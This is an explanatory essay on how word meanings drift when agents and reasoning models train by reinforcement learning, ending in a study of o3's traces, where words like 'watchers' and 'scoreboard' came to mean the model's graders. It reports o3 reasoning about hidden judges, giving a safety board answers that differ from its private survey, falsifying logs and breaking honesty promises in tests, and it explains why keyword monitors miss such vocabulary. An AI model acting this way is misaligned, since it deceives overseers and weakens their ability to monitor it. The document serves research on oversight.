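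The strongest agent, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the partner rarely bargained further. The agent's "Deal" was no longer good evidence that the bargaining was over. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to use these phrases to get its offers accepted, but they don't report how often this happened.

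### Translating through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which one agent translates a French sentence into English and a second translates the English into German. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The researchers kept the correct English translation out of training and used it only to measure drift with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference.

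Training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. In one trained model, "punk" had come to mean "child". The first agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 examples that had "child" in the reference translation. In the examples printed in the paper, the second agent translated "punk" as "kind", the German for "child". No training text linked "punk" with children, so the two agents must have acquired the new meaning during reward training.

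The same messages were also repetitive, as in "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". The first agent had no incentive to end a message and tended to repeat one token, so the researchers capped the length. "Punk" is therefore a clear case of semantic drift, but the text around it was not fluent.

Adding a reward for fluent English, scored by a separate language model, brought the English score back to between 21.63 and 25.05. Some words still had the wrong meaning, because a fluent sentence, such as one about a punk on a rock, can still describe the wrong thing. When the researchers also rewarded messages for matching a picture of the scene, the English score rose slightly further and they saw no more swapped words. The German score reached about 28, higher than without either constraint, so the agents could do well without a private code.

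### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a reference game in which a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener picks the scene described. Both agents score 1 if the listener is right and −1 if not. The researchers trained speakers in several ways and sorted the failures into three kinds.

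*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency and grammar, measured by the log-probability of a message under a general language model. For example, a speaker fine-tuned on the reward alone produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word.

*Semantic drift* is a mismatch between the literal meaning of a message and the scene it describes. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. It is measured by the log-probability of the message under a captioning model that takes the picture as input. This model also gives ungrammatical text a low score, so the measure isn't independent of the first measure. The "camping" speaker scored worst on both.

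*Pragmatic drift* is a difference between how the trained listener and a person interpret the same message. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by comparing how often each picks the right scene. To isolate it, they had a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When reinforcement learning updated the listener and the speaker's method of choosing captions but left both agents' image-processing networks fixed, the listener picked the right scene in 88% of games and people in 92%. When it also updated those networks, the listener's rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

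In one of these games, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only have guessed which scene was meant, but the listener picked correctly. The pair may have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or something as obscure as darker pixels. Checking the sentence's grammar or truth would not have revealed such a shift in meaning.

People understood three of four speakers better when the speakers had trained with a listener that was trained on human captions and then frozen. The gains were at most 6 percentage points, and the fourth speaker did slightly worse.

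### Seeded iterated learning

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) built a toy language of 25 words, one for each value of an object's five properties. After pretraining, the sender's most likely word for concept 22 was the correct one, word 22. Word 21 gradually replaced it during further training.

Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, repeats a short cycle:

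1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher with its partner on the task.
3. Have the teacher write a set of messages.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate them.

The imitation phase is short so that the student picks up the regular patterns in the teacher's language and misses most of the quirks. In the French–English–German game, ordinary training raised the German score from 15.68 to 27.11 but cut the English score from 29.39 to 14.5. With seeded iterated learning, the German score reached 28.29 and the English score stayed at 29.4. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway and went back to ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising, so the pressure to drift was still present late in training.

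Lu and colleagues also tested the older remedy of mixing in supervised updates. Weighting human text heavily protected the English but lowered the German score by more than 3 points. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the team reported that this method could collapse late in training, while their own method made the agents worse at predicting human text. They therefore combined the two.

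The evidence on KL penalties, which developers still use on reasoning models, was mixed. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a penalty reduced drift, but Lu and colleagues found that theirs worsened both the task score and the language score compared with no penalty. They attributed this to the part of the penalty that rewards randomness.

### How two messages can swap meanings

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) worked out when drift happens in a simple game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor, which sees only the message, pushes the red or blue button. The pair scores 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

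Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message an English speaker would send, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the message says in English. The pair succeeds if both follow English or if neither does, since two reversals cancel out. The expected reward is

$$J = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 when both probabilities are 1 or both are 0. In the second case, "push red" means "push the blue button", and the pair never fails.

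Training changes each probability in proportion to its effect on the reward:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = 2\theta_E - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = 2\theta_I - 1$$

(The paper's versions are half as large, which affects only the speed of learning.) Each agent therefore adapts to how the other currently uses the messages. Suppose the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor, which is still poor at the task, starts at 0.2. The instructor's probability rises at a rate of 0.4, but the executor's falls at a rate of 0.6. The executor drops below one half before the instructor climbs above it, and both then go to 0, so the executor ends up with the reverse of the English meanings it started with.

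If the instructor had started at 0.4, both $\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ would have gone to 1. Adding the two equations shows that the sum $\theta_I + \theta_E$ always moves away from 1, so the meanings swap if the sum starts below 1 and settle on English if it starts above 1.

### How a second task can hold the meanings in place

Now add a second task with the opposite rule, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. It has its own instructor but shares the executor. Let $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$ be the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. In English, the first should be 1 and the second 0. If the reward is the average over both tasks, then

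$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = \theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{I1}} = \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{I2}} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \theta_E$$

The executor again starts at 0.7 and both instructors at 0.2. The first instructor is mostly wrong for its task, which pushes the executor towards the reversed meanings. The second starts with the same value but is mostly right for its task, which pushes the executor equally hard towards English. The executor therefore doesn't move at first, but the instructors adapt to it, so $\theta_{I1}$ rises and $\theta_{I2}$ falls. Once the two instructors differ, both push the executor towards English, and its value goes to 1.

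Jacob and colleagues prove that this always happens if the executor starts above one half and the instructors start out identical. It can fail if the instructors start out different. If they start at 0.1 and 0.9, for example, each is mostly wrong for its own task, and by the same equations an executor that starts at 0.7 ends at 0 despite the second task. The proof also assumes that learning proceeds in infinitely small steps and that each agent has a single parameter, so the executor can't, for example, learn to push red whatever the message. The researchers leave more complex agents to future work.

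### Results in the strategy game

They then tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and attack the opponent's base. An instructor network chose commands for an executor network that controlled the units. Both networks first learned from 76,045 pairs of instructions and actions recorded from human players. They then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw.

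The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions. Its sentences couldn't become ungrammatical or start to loop, so any drift had to be in how the executor responded to them. For multitask training, the researchers made versions of the game that differed in how effective each type of unit was against the others. Each version had its own instructor, and all versions shared one executor.

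The test for drift paired executors with instructors that had not trained with them. The table gives win rates for an executor trained only on the original game, one trained on it for three times as long, and one trained on three versions of the game. The last two played the same total number of games.

| Instructor | Rules | One version | One version, three times as long | Three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
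| Trained with the executor | Original | 65.7% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Imitates human players | Original | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained separately on version D | D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained separately on version E | E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained separately on version F | F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

Of the two executors that played equally many games, the one trained on a single version won about 10 percentage points more often when each was paired with its own instructor. When both were paired with the instructor that imitated people, it won slightly less often than the other. Its win rate fell by 28 points, while the other's fell by 16. The imitating instructor's weaker strategy must account for some of both drops, but it can't explain the difference between them.

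In a more direct test, Jacob and colleagues instructed an executor to build particular units and recorded what it built. For each unit named, they calculated the share of times the executor built a different one, then added up these shares. The total was 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three, so multitask training reduced the confusion but didn't remove it. There is no matching total from before reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show how much of the confusion was new.

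The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than most, towards "spearman". The researchers attribute this to spearmen being slightly stronger in the original game, which means an executor that misreads the order wins more often. The reward may therefore have favoured the wrong code, unlike in the button game, where the reward is the same for either code.

### From two agents to one reasoning model

A reasoning model writes its trace and reads it back with the same weights. If it swapped the meanings of two words in both writing and reading, it would reach the same answers and get the same outcome-based reward. As with the pair of agents, the reward therefore doesn't favor the words' usual meanings.

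A single network has a safer starting point than two separate agents. In the button game, meanings swap only if the two agents disagree enough at the start. A pretrained model has learned to write and read from the same text, so its writing and reading should agree from the start. But the button game has only two codes, and the agents must go through a period of low reward to switch between them. A word in a reasoning trace can gain a second sense gradually, in places where the answer doesn't depend on it.

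Lewis and colleagues froze the partner, but a reasoning model has no separate partner to hold the old meaning fixed, and any update can change both how the model writes a word and how it reads it. Developers can still use supervised updates on human text. They can also run a version of the pairing test, in which an early checkpoint continues traces that a late one began. If the early checkpoint misreads those traces in ways the late one doesn't, the words may have changed their meaning.

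Developers train reasoning models on many kinds of task, but this may protect word meanings less than multitask training does in the button game. The executor in that game can't tell which task it is in, so it has to interpret "push red" the same way in both. A reasoning model has the prompt in its context and could use a word in one sense for mathematics and in another for code.

The executor with the two buttons has only the message to go on, but a reasoning model also has the prompt, so it might work out the answer from the problem and hardly use its trace. Sullivan and Koller, whose proof concerns drift in single reasoning models, checked for this by replacing each trace with traces of similar length that the model had written for other problems. The original answer became less likely on average for every model they tested, so the content of the traces mattered. Because they swapped whole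 traces, the test can't show which words the answers depended on.

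## "Watchers" and "scoreboard" in the training of OpenAI's o3

The most direct evidence that words in a reasoning model changed meaning during reinforcement learning comes from o3, a commercial OpenAI model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's training. All four became more common and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever was judging the model. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might pursue hidden aims, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They could read o3's full reasoning traces, which ordinary users don't see.

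### The training run and the tests

The checkpoints come from one stretch of o3's capabilities training, which rewards a model for success at tasks such as coding. OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety training, and the run included no tests like those the researchers later used on the checkpoints. Because the checkpoints all come from the same run, the differences between them must have arisen during reinforcement learning. The word study starts early in that training, not with the base model, so it can't show whether a use that later became common existed before the training began.

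For the word study, the researchers used five environments, which are simulated situations where the model can act as well as answer:

- *Powerseeking Survey Falsification*: the model privately fills in a survey that will decide what a later deployment may do, then has to send a copy to a safety board that refuses upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking.
- *Sandbagging QA (No Goal)*: the model answers test questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing its abilities and not being deployed.
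- *Impossible Coding Task*: the model gets a software task that nobody could complete, and can either admit this or claim to have finished.
- *Log Falsification*: the model, under orders to keep a treatment plant running, records a value above the permitted limit and may falsify the log.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma*: the model plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or defect, and may deceive the other player to raise its score.

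In each of the five environments, the model has a possible reason to mislead someone, and so a reason to consider who is checking. In a footnote on OpenAI's site, the researchers explain that they first picked these environments for technical reasons and had no principled reason to pool them. They kept using them because their tasks and incentives are fairly varied.

### Reasoning about the judge

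Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story in its prompt. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game, such as a monster's weakness listed in the rulebook, to decide what a character does. In the coding environment, for example, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work. In the log environment, it reasoned about whether a language model would score its answer for believability.

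They chose such a broad term partly because the model's own vocabulary was imprecise. Schoen said in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that models use words such as "evaluation" and "benchmark" more or less interchangeably. One late trace from the log environment mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" within a few lines, so a reader can't tell from either phrase whether the model believed it was being evaluated or trained.

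Metagaming became more common over the training run. On a wider set of alignment tests, the rate at which the model wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On hard engineering tests that rate stayed at zero, although metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer traces don't explain the rise, because in Log Falsification the proportion of traces with metagaming grew steadily while the amount of reasoning per trace stayed roughly constant.

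However, when the researchers asked the model afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. They suggest that the model may have become more inclined to mention being tested without becoming better at detecting tests. A model that writes more about its judges also needs words for them, which makes it harder to establish what those words mean.

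### The four words

Schoen and Nitishinskaya pooled the five environments and measured how often the four words occurred at each checkpoint, and how often they referred to something outside the scenario's story. The words were rare early in the run but became more frequent as training continued, and a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the story.

Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution in an interview that, at first, a "watcher" might be something within the problem that checks the answer. Later, the model would write that watchers might judge how it answered, meaning somebody outside the problem. He finds "watchers" fairly coherent in what it refers to, compared with stranger words in the same traces, such as "illusions".

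When a word becomes more frequent, its ordinary sense can become more common even as a new sense takes a larger share of its uses. Suppose a word occurs 100 times at an early checkpoint and refers to an outside judge in 20 of those uses. At a late checkpoint, it occurs 500 times and refers to an outside judge in 300. The new sense's share has tripled from 20% to 60%, but the ordinary sense has also become more common, rising from 80 uses to 200. A reader who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that the model was abandoning the ordinary sense.

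The four words also differ in how far their later use is from their existing meanings. In writing about machine learning, "reward" already means the score that drives training, so a model could use it this way without inventing a new meaning. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" require a small extension, from a display of points or a program that combines data to whatever collects the model's marks. "Watchers" is the most general of the four, since it can refer to anyone who watches. The case for a new meaning is therefore weakest for "reward", and pooling the four words in a study could hide these differences.

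### "Redwood" as a general term

Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation whose name OpenAI's models use surprisingly often. METR, which tests the abilities of frontier models, observed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to other organisations, such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote this remark and suggest that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five environments, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

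The meanings of names widen in the same way in human languages. In Britain, people call almost any vacuum cleaner a hoover, whichever company made it. If "Redwood" has widened like this, readers can't tell from a trace that mentions a Redwood test who wrote the test.

The researchers found that the uses of "Redwood" varied between environments but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment. The oddest uses involved names such as "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", and tended to appear where the model was reasoning about similar tasks that it seemed to remember and may have made up. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist (2026) describes the same habit in o3 and other OpenAI models, which use the name for alignment researchers in general and possibly for some unrelated ideas.

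The interpretations offered by METR and by Schoen and Nitishinskaya lead to different predictions. If the model believes that Redwood Research wrote a test, it should drop the name when the prompt credits the test to someone else. It should also draw on what it knows about the organisation, for example by recalling its papers. If "Redwood" has become a general term, the model may keep calling the test a Redwood task even when the prompt names another author. Researchers could check this by changing one line of a prompt.

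Even if the meaning of "Redwood" has widened, the published figures don't show when, because they break down its uses by environment and not by checkpoint, unlike the figures for the other four words. The model could have learned the broader meaning before reinforcement learning, perhaps from web text in which Redwood's name often appears near discussions of deceptive AI.

### Who decided what each word referred to

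A language model probably judged the sense of each occurrence, and the shares depend on those judgements. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that the judge was "an instance of a model or something". Schoen and Nitishinskaya read many traces themselves to find the words, but they do not report comparing the sense labels with human judgements.

The researchers do mention a likely error in a related label. One automatic grader checked for metagaming, and another checked for the narrower belief that the model was in an alignment test. Every trace with the narrower belief should also count as metagaming, but a few were not labeled that way. The researchers attribute these cases to grader errors on ambiguous text. In one such trace, o3 had written that tasks of "this game" had historically been about ethical decisions, which could refer to the story or to the test.

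Random errors of this kind would add noise without creating a trend, but a labelling model could also make more errors on text from later in o3's training. At late checkpoints, the text around an ambiguous "watchers" more often discusses hidden tests and scoring, which makes the outside sense seem more likely. If the labelling model relies too heavily on that text, the measured share of the outside sense will rise even when o3 is still using the word for the characters in the story.

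People could check for this by labelling a sample of uses from each checkpoint, then labelling them again with nearby sentences about grading removed. If many labels changed, the trend would depend largely on the surrounding discussion.

### Where the story ends

Labelling also requires separating the scenario in the prompt from the world outside it, which is difficult in several of the environments. The sandbagging prompt tells the model that it is in an evaluation and that its score will affect deployment. If o3 then writes that "the scoreboard" will show a high mark, it could mean the evaluation in the prompt or the real process that grades its response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "reward" could mean the points in the game or the score the model expects from training. In the survey, "watchers" could refer to the safety board in the scenario.

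Nostalgebraist argues that the boundary depends on what the writer of a prompt had in mind. Suppose two people write the same coding prompt. One thinks of grading as separate from the task, while the other expects the model to consider how someone will assess its work. A remark about the grader is outside the story for the first writer and inside it for the second, although the model sees identical text. Nostalgebraist notes that the researchers don't seem to have published the instructions given to their metagaming judge.

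Schoen replied in the same discussion that the concept was loose and could be improved, but that many cases were clear. For example, a model might decide not to cheat on a coding task because a monitor could be watching, when nothing in the task mentions a monitor. He seems right about traces like that one. The criticism also weakens a trend less than it weakens any single percentage. If the judge applies the same arbitrary threshold at every checkpoint, a rising share still reflects a change in the traces. Borderline cases matter more if they become more common during training, as they may when the model starts to mix up the game and the grading.

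### A change of meaning or a change of subject

The harder problem is that o3 may have kept using these words in the same way and only written about its judges more often. The rise in metagaming is direct evidence that the model's subject matter changed. Over the same run, o3 also considered a wider range of ideas in its traces about what an environment might reward, and it more often searched its files for a "grader" that it assumed was there.

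Further evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on interpreting traces. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from o3's capabilities training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

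At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's beliefs about its grader affected its actions much more by then. This would have given o3 more to write about graders even if its vocabulary had stayed the same.

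A word can refer to different things as the subject changes while keeping the same definition. "The president", for example, refers to different people in newspapers from different years. "Watchers" might be similar. It could mean "those who watch" throughout the training run but refer to story characters in some traces and graders in others. That would still count as semantic drift, but a milder kind than if the word acquired a new sense that readers had to learn.

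The pooled figures could also reflect a change in which environments each word's uses came from. At the late checkpoint, metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples from the Impossible Coding Task, 54.9% from Log Falsification and 23.5% from the sandbagging test. If "reward" occurred mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma at first and mostly in the coding task later, its pooled share of outside uses could rise even if the share within each environment stayed the same.

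The early shares may also be imprecise, since the words were rare then. If a checkpoint used "aggregator" only eight times and two of those uses pointed outside the story, the measured share would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 65% even if the eight uses were independent. Publishing the number of occurrences for each word, environment and checkpoint would show how imprecise the shares are.

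### Data that would separate them

One way to tell the explanations apart is to find passages about an outside judge at each checkpoint and record what the model calls the judge. Researchers would find these passages by reading, without searching for particular words. Suppose they found 40 passages at an early checkpoint, one of which used "watchers", and 800 at a late checkpoint, 200 of which used it. If o3 had only begun to mention a judge more often, the early rate of 2.5% would have given about 20 late passages with "watchers". The other 180 would show that o3 had changed its name for the judge.

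The sandbagging test already has two versions that suit this purpose. In the default version, scoring above a threshold blocks deployment, and in the other, scoring below it does. Both versions make it clear to the model that it is being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that discussion of the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the default version. If "scoreboard" came to refer to an outside judge in both versions, the word's meaning had probably changed. If this happened only in the default version, the shift probably reflected what the model was discussing.

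Another control would be an environment in which o3 rarely thinks about oversight. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a reply on behalf of the researchers describes such an environment, with about 100 variants, in which the model has permission to do things that would otherwise look alarming. The model reasoned at length about grading in only one variant, which asked for a realistic phishing email for a training course. If it used "watchers" for graders in the other variants, that would be hard to attribute to a general preoccupation with grading.

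Researchers could also look at how the model introduces the word. A writer who gives a familiar word a new referent usually has to explain it until the new use is settled, as in "the watchers, meaning whoever grades this". If early traces tended to explain "watchers" and late ones used it without explanation, that would suggest a convention had formed. Having an early checkpoint continue late traces would show whether the earlier model could follow them.

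Metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the deployed version of o3. The remaining uses of "watchers" in the deployed model's traces could show whether the word had gone back to meaning characters in the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the model may have stopped writing about its judges without having stopped reasoning about them, so a return to the ordinary sense would not show whether that reasoning had stopped.

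None of these comparisons would show how common such shifts are, because the sense shares come from one training run of one model. The researchers say that metagaming also rose in more recent runs, but they give no sense shares for those runs. The same four words might not shift in another model, which could use different names for its judges or keep using "grader".

If the labels are roughly right, the evidence so far firmly supports the claim that these words came to refer to things outside the story more often in o3's traces. The evidence is weaker that o3 would have meant something different by "watchers" in the same context at the start of the run.

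### Why the words were hard to find

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that spotting these terms took extensive manual review. Words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" were easier to find because they stand out when a program compares word frequencies in the traces with those in general web text. According to OpenAI's version of the post, the web data dates from 2017, before text written by language models became common on the web.

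Such a ranking easily misses ordinary words like "scoreboard" and "reward". It also compares the traces with web text from 2017, which contains relatively little about the daily work of coding agents, so harmless technical words will probably rank high too. Someone who checked the list from the top might work through many of them before reaching "aggregator".

Reading single sentences doesn't help much either, since a remark about "the watchers" looks odd only to someone who knows that nothing earlier introduced them. Checking that means reading the prompt and the whole trace, which is long. One trace from the survey environment, which Schoen went through with his interviewer, runs to about 13 pages. He told The Cognitive Revolution that another model's attempts at some recent cybersecurity tests had produced traces of about 100 million tokens each, too long for anyone to read in full.

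Even "myself" may refer to something unusual in o3's traces, though a frequency ranking is unlikely to flag it as a strange word. Schoen has the impression that o3 uses it, often with a capital M, for the particular instance doing the reasoning, and treats "ChatGPT" as something partly separate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he recalls, the model reasoned that its opponent was probably ChatGPT, which would cooperate, so "myself" could defect. A reader who took the two names to mean the same thing would misunderstand the plan. Schoen calls this reading speculative and gives no figures on whether the use changed during training.

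### What this means for keyword monitors

A company that learns about "scoreboard" can add it to the list of words its monitor searches for, but this may not help much. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that people confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would include about 10 with metagaming. Suppose five of these use "scoreboard", and another 100 conversations are about real scoreboards in games and sports software. The monitor would flag 105 conversations, and only about 5% of them would contain metagaming.

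The low rate also makes new words hard to discover in everyday use. Someone who read conversations at random would have to read about 10,000, on average, to find one example. The true rate could be higher, since the 0.01% includes only conversations that a monitor had flagged. If the monitor missed a conversation because the model used an unfamiliar word for its grader, nobody would have reviewed it. The researchers could find "watchers" and "aggregator" because they were reading traces from tests that made metagaming common.

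A language model that reads whole traces can do better than a word search, especially with the right prompt. A monitor prompted to look for mentions of graders has to recognise the name the trace uses for them. It could instead list every person or system in the trace and check whether the prompt or the files introduce each one. This would flag "the watchers" even if the monitor had never seen the word used that way. It would also flag things the model had made up, such as half-remembered tasks, and somebody would have to filter these out. The method would work least well where the scenario already includes judges. In the survey environment, for example, "the board" could come to mean whoever grades the model, and the monitor would match it to the safety board in the prompt.

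## "Disclaim" and "illusions": whether meanings change without repetition loops

The most conspicuous words in o3's traces are "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "marinade" and "vantage". They appear where an English speaker would use a different word or none, and in some traces they repeat in long strings. If they appeared only in those strings, they would be symptoms of a malfunction and reveal little about meaning. But if they also have recognisable uses in traces that don't loop, a filter for repetition would miss a real change in vocabulary.

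### Scattered words and strings of words

OpenAI has published a complete trace from the survey environment, written by a late checkpoint from before o3's safety training. The model gives power-seeking answers in the private survey and harmless ones to the safety board, which then asks whether the two sets match. The trace gives two options, which are to confirm, which would be a lie, or to "disclaim (tell board we changed)". In ordinary English, "disclaim" means to deny responsibility for something or give up a claim to it, so using it to mean "admit" nearly reverses its meaning.

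Elsewhere in the same trace, "disclaim" introduces a caveat, and once it seems to stand for the user's message, which the model then copies out. "Marinade" refers in one place to the environment around the conversation and in another to the survey file. "Vantage" sometimes means a point of view, as in English, and sometimes means access, as when the model writes that it can't see the evaluation code. Other uses have no obvious meaning, such as the phrase "makes illusions", which appears in brackets after several unrelated remarks and can be skipped without losing anything.

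The odd words are sparse while the model works through the survey options one at a time. They are much more frequent after the board's question, when the model tries to recall similar tasks that it may have made up.

The trace also contains doubled words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", but the model moves on to something new each time. None of this repetition comes near the threshold that Pipis and colleagues set for looping. In a trace from the sandbagging test, also published by OpenAI, "illusions" seems to mean hidden catches in a task. Another trace released by OpenAI, from a set of questions about oversight, contains the phrase "internal illusions of oversight", which is almost ordinary English.

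The deployed version of o3 could get stuck in repetition loops. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay critical of the company, quotes the string "they escalate—they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim" from o3's traces.

The verbs there have no objects and the string is not part of a sentence, so a reader cannot work out a meaning from the context.

### The same words in GPT-5

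METR's *Evaluation reports* list an August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, made in partnership with OpenAI. METR saw many mentions of "marinade" in the traces but couldn't determine what the word meant. In one excerpt, GPT-5 is writing a program that gets a weaker model to solve coding problems. It says it "must ensure marinade" and then adds a line about calling the weaker model.

Another excerpt uses "illusions" and "overshadow" in very short sentences, some with only quotation marks where a word should be. This use of quotation marks seems to be new in GPT-5. Other traces from the same evaluation are terse but readable, including one where the model infers from a file's metadata that it is in a test of refusals.

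One user asked GPT-5 what it had meant by "marinade" and was told that it was shorthand for a requirement that must be "baked into" the solution. This fits METR's excerpt well. But another user who asked several times got many unrelated answers, including letting something soak in. In a new chat, the model is probably guessing from the cooking sense, as a person would.

GPT-5 adds little independent evidence. If OpenAI built it from o3 or trained it on o3's traces, it would have inherited the words.

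### Schoen's claim about safety training

Schoen at first thought that capabilities training had caused all the degradation in o3's traces. In 2026, after gaining access to checkpoints from before safety training, he reported that their traces lacked the extreme repetition. He now attributes the heavy repetition almost entirely to the safety training that followed. The earlier traces did contain new terms, however, and the meanings of those terms changed as capabilities training went on.

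That training used a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* explains that the fine-tuning examples include a chain of thought containing the safety policies and reasoning about them, and that the model learns to reproduce both this text and the answer. OpenAI's system card for o3 confirms that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and applies its safety policies through deliberative alignment. Safety training therefore acted directly on o3's traces.

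The result surprised Schoen, since one might expect imitating examples to make traces tidier. There is no established explanation. If a model with the same habits wrote the examples, they may have contained doublings that fine-tuning then amplified. OpenAI could check by counting the doublings in the examples.

The published traces support the timing part of the claim. In the discussion of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's post, Schoen gives another extract from before safety training, in which odd words appear among steps a reader can follow. The short doublings in the survey trace show that there was already some repetition at that stage.

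The chart of "watchers", "scoreboard" and two other terms supports the claim that meanings change, but it leaves out the conspicuous words "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows". OpenAI's version of the post contrasts these words with the charted terms and associates them with degenerate reasoning. The best evidence of changing meanings therefore concerns different words from those involved in the loops. The survey trace connects the two groups slightly, because in it the model uses "scoreboard" for whatever will grade its actions, and the trace contains no loops. But without counts for "disclaim" at each checkpoint, nobody can tell whether its odd senses developed during reinforcement learning or were there at the start.

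The evidence that safety training caused the loops is weaker than the evidence about when they appeared. It comes from comparing a checkpoint before safety training with the model after it, and anything else OpenAI changed in between could be responsible. Schoen himself says the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning must affect legibility. OpenAI has released a handful of full transcripts and none of the checkpoints, so outside researchers can't measure how often either version loops.

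### What remains when the loops are gone

Nostalgebraist agrees that the loops look non-functional and that reinforcement learning did not cause them, but still finds the loop-free traces much harder to read than those of any other model. That comparison is in dispute.

This is compatible with Schoen's claim, because he is mainly concerned with meaning and Nostalgebraist with legibility. The survey trace would be hard to read even for someone who knew every sense of "disclaim", because the model also drops articles, changes the subject abruptly and keeps referring to "ICS" tasks without saying what the letters stand for.

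The two also disagree about what the safety training shows. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI trained o3 directly on traces and made them less legible, so we can't assume that training on traces makes them clearer. Schoen replies that this confuses fine-tuning on traces with reinforcement learning on them, and that reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The distinction matters for any explanation of the loops, but no published experiment compares the two methods on o3.

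*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* goes further and argues that o3's traces were optimised to be illegible to "the watchers". The excerpts it quotes can't establish that, since a malfunction could produce the same strings. A reply to the post on LessWrong objects that legibility differs from monitorability and cites tests in which o3 was about as monitorable as o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Those results are evidence against a general attempt at concealment, but they don't show whether a monitor would interpret "disclaim" correctly in a given sentence.

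### Whether the odd words do any work

In Schoen's extract, the model is reasoning about how a test could tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. It writes "But overshadow parted illusions:" and then objects that a typical model would score well unless it failed on purpose. In the survey trace, "disclaim disclaim illusions:" also comes before a caveat. "But note:" would fit in both places, so the phrases may mark a turn in the argument even if the individual words mean nothing.

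Alternatively, the words may persist without ever having helped, like an athlete's superstitions. The reward for a right answer reinforces the whole trace, including any odd phrases the model used on a long problem.

Schoen's own guess combines these ideas: some process first produces the repetitions and unnatural uses, the model later learns to use some of them, and the words end up with meanings that vary by context and are only sometimes coherent. If so, a single trace can contain both meaningful and empty uses of "disclaim".

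An informal test seemed to support the view that the words are empty. Someone asked o3 for a sudoku puzzle and inserted "disclaim", "marinade", "illusions" and similar words into the request. o3 carried out the request without commenting on them. When the tester inserted random words such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer" instead, o3 remarked on them and they influenced the result. The tester suggested that words like "disclaim" work as padding, shifting the model's internal state in some simple direction without carrying a meaning.

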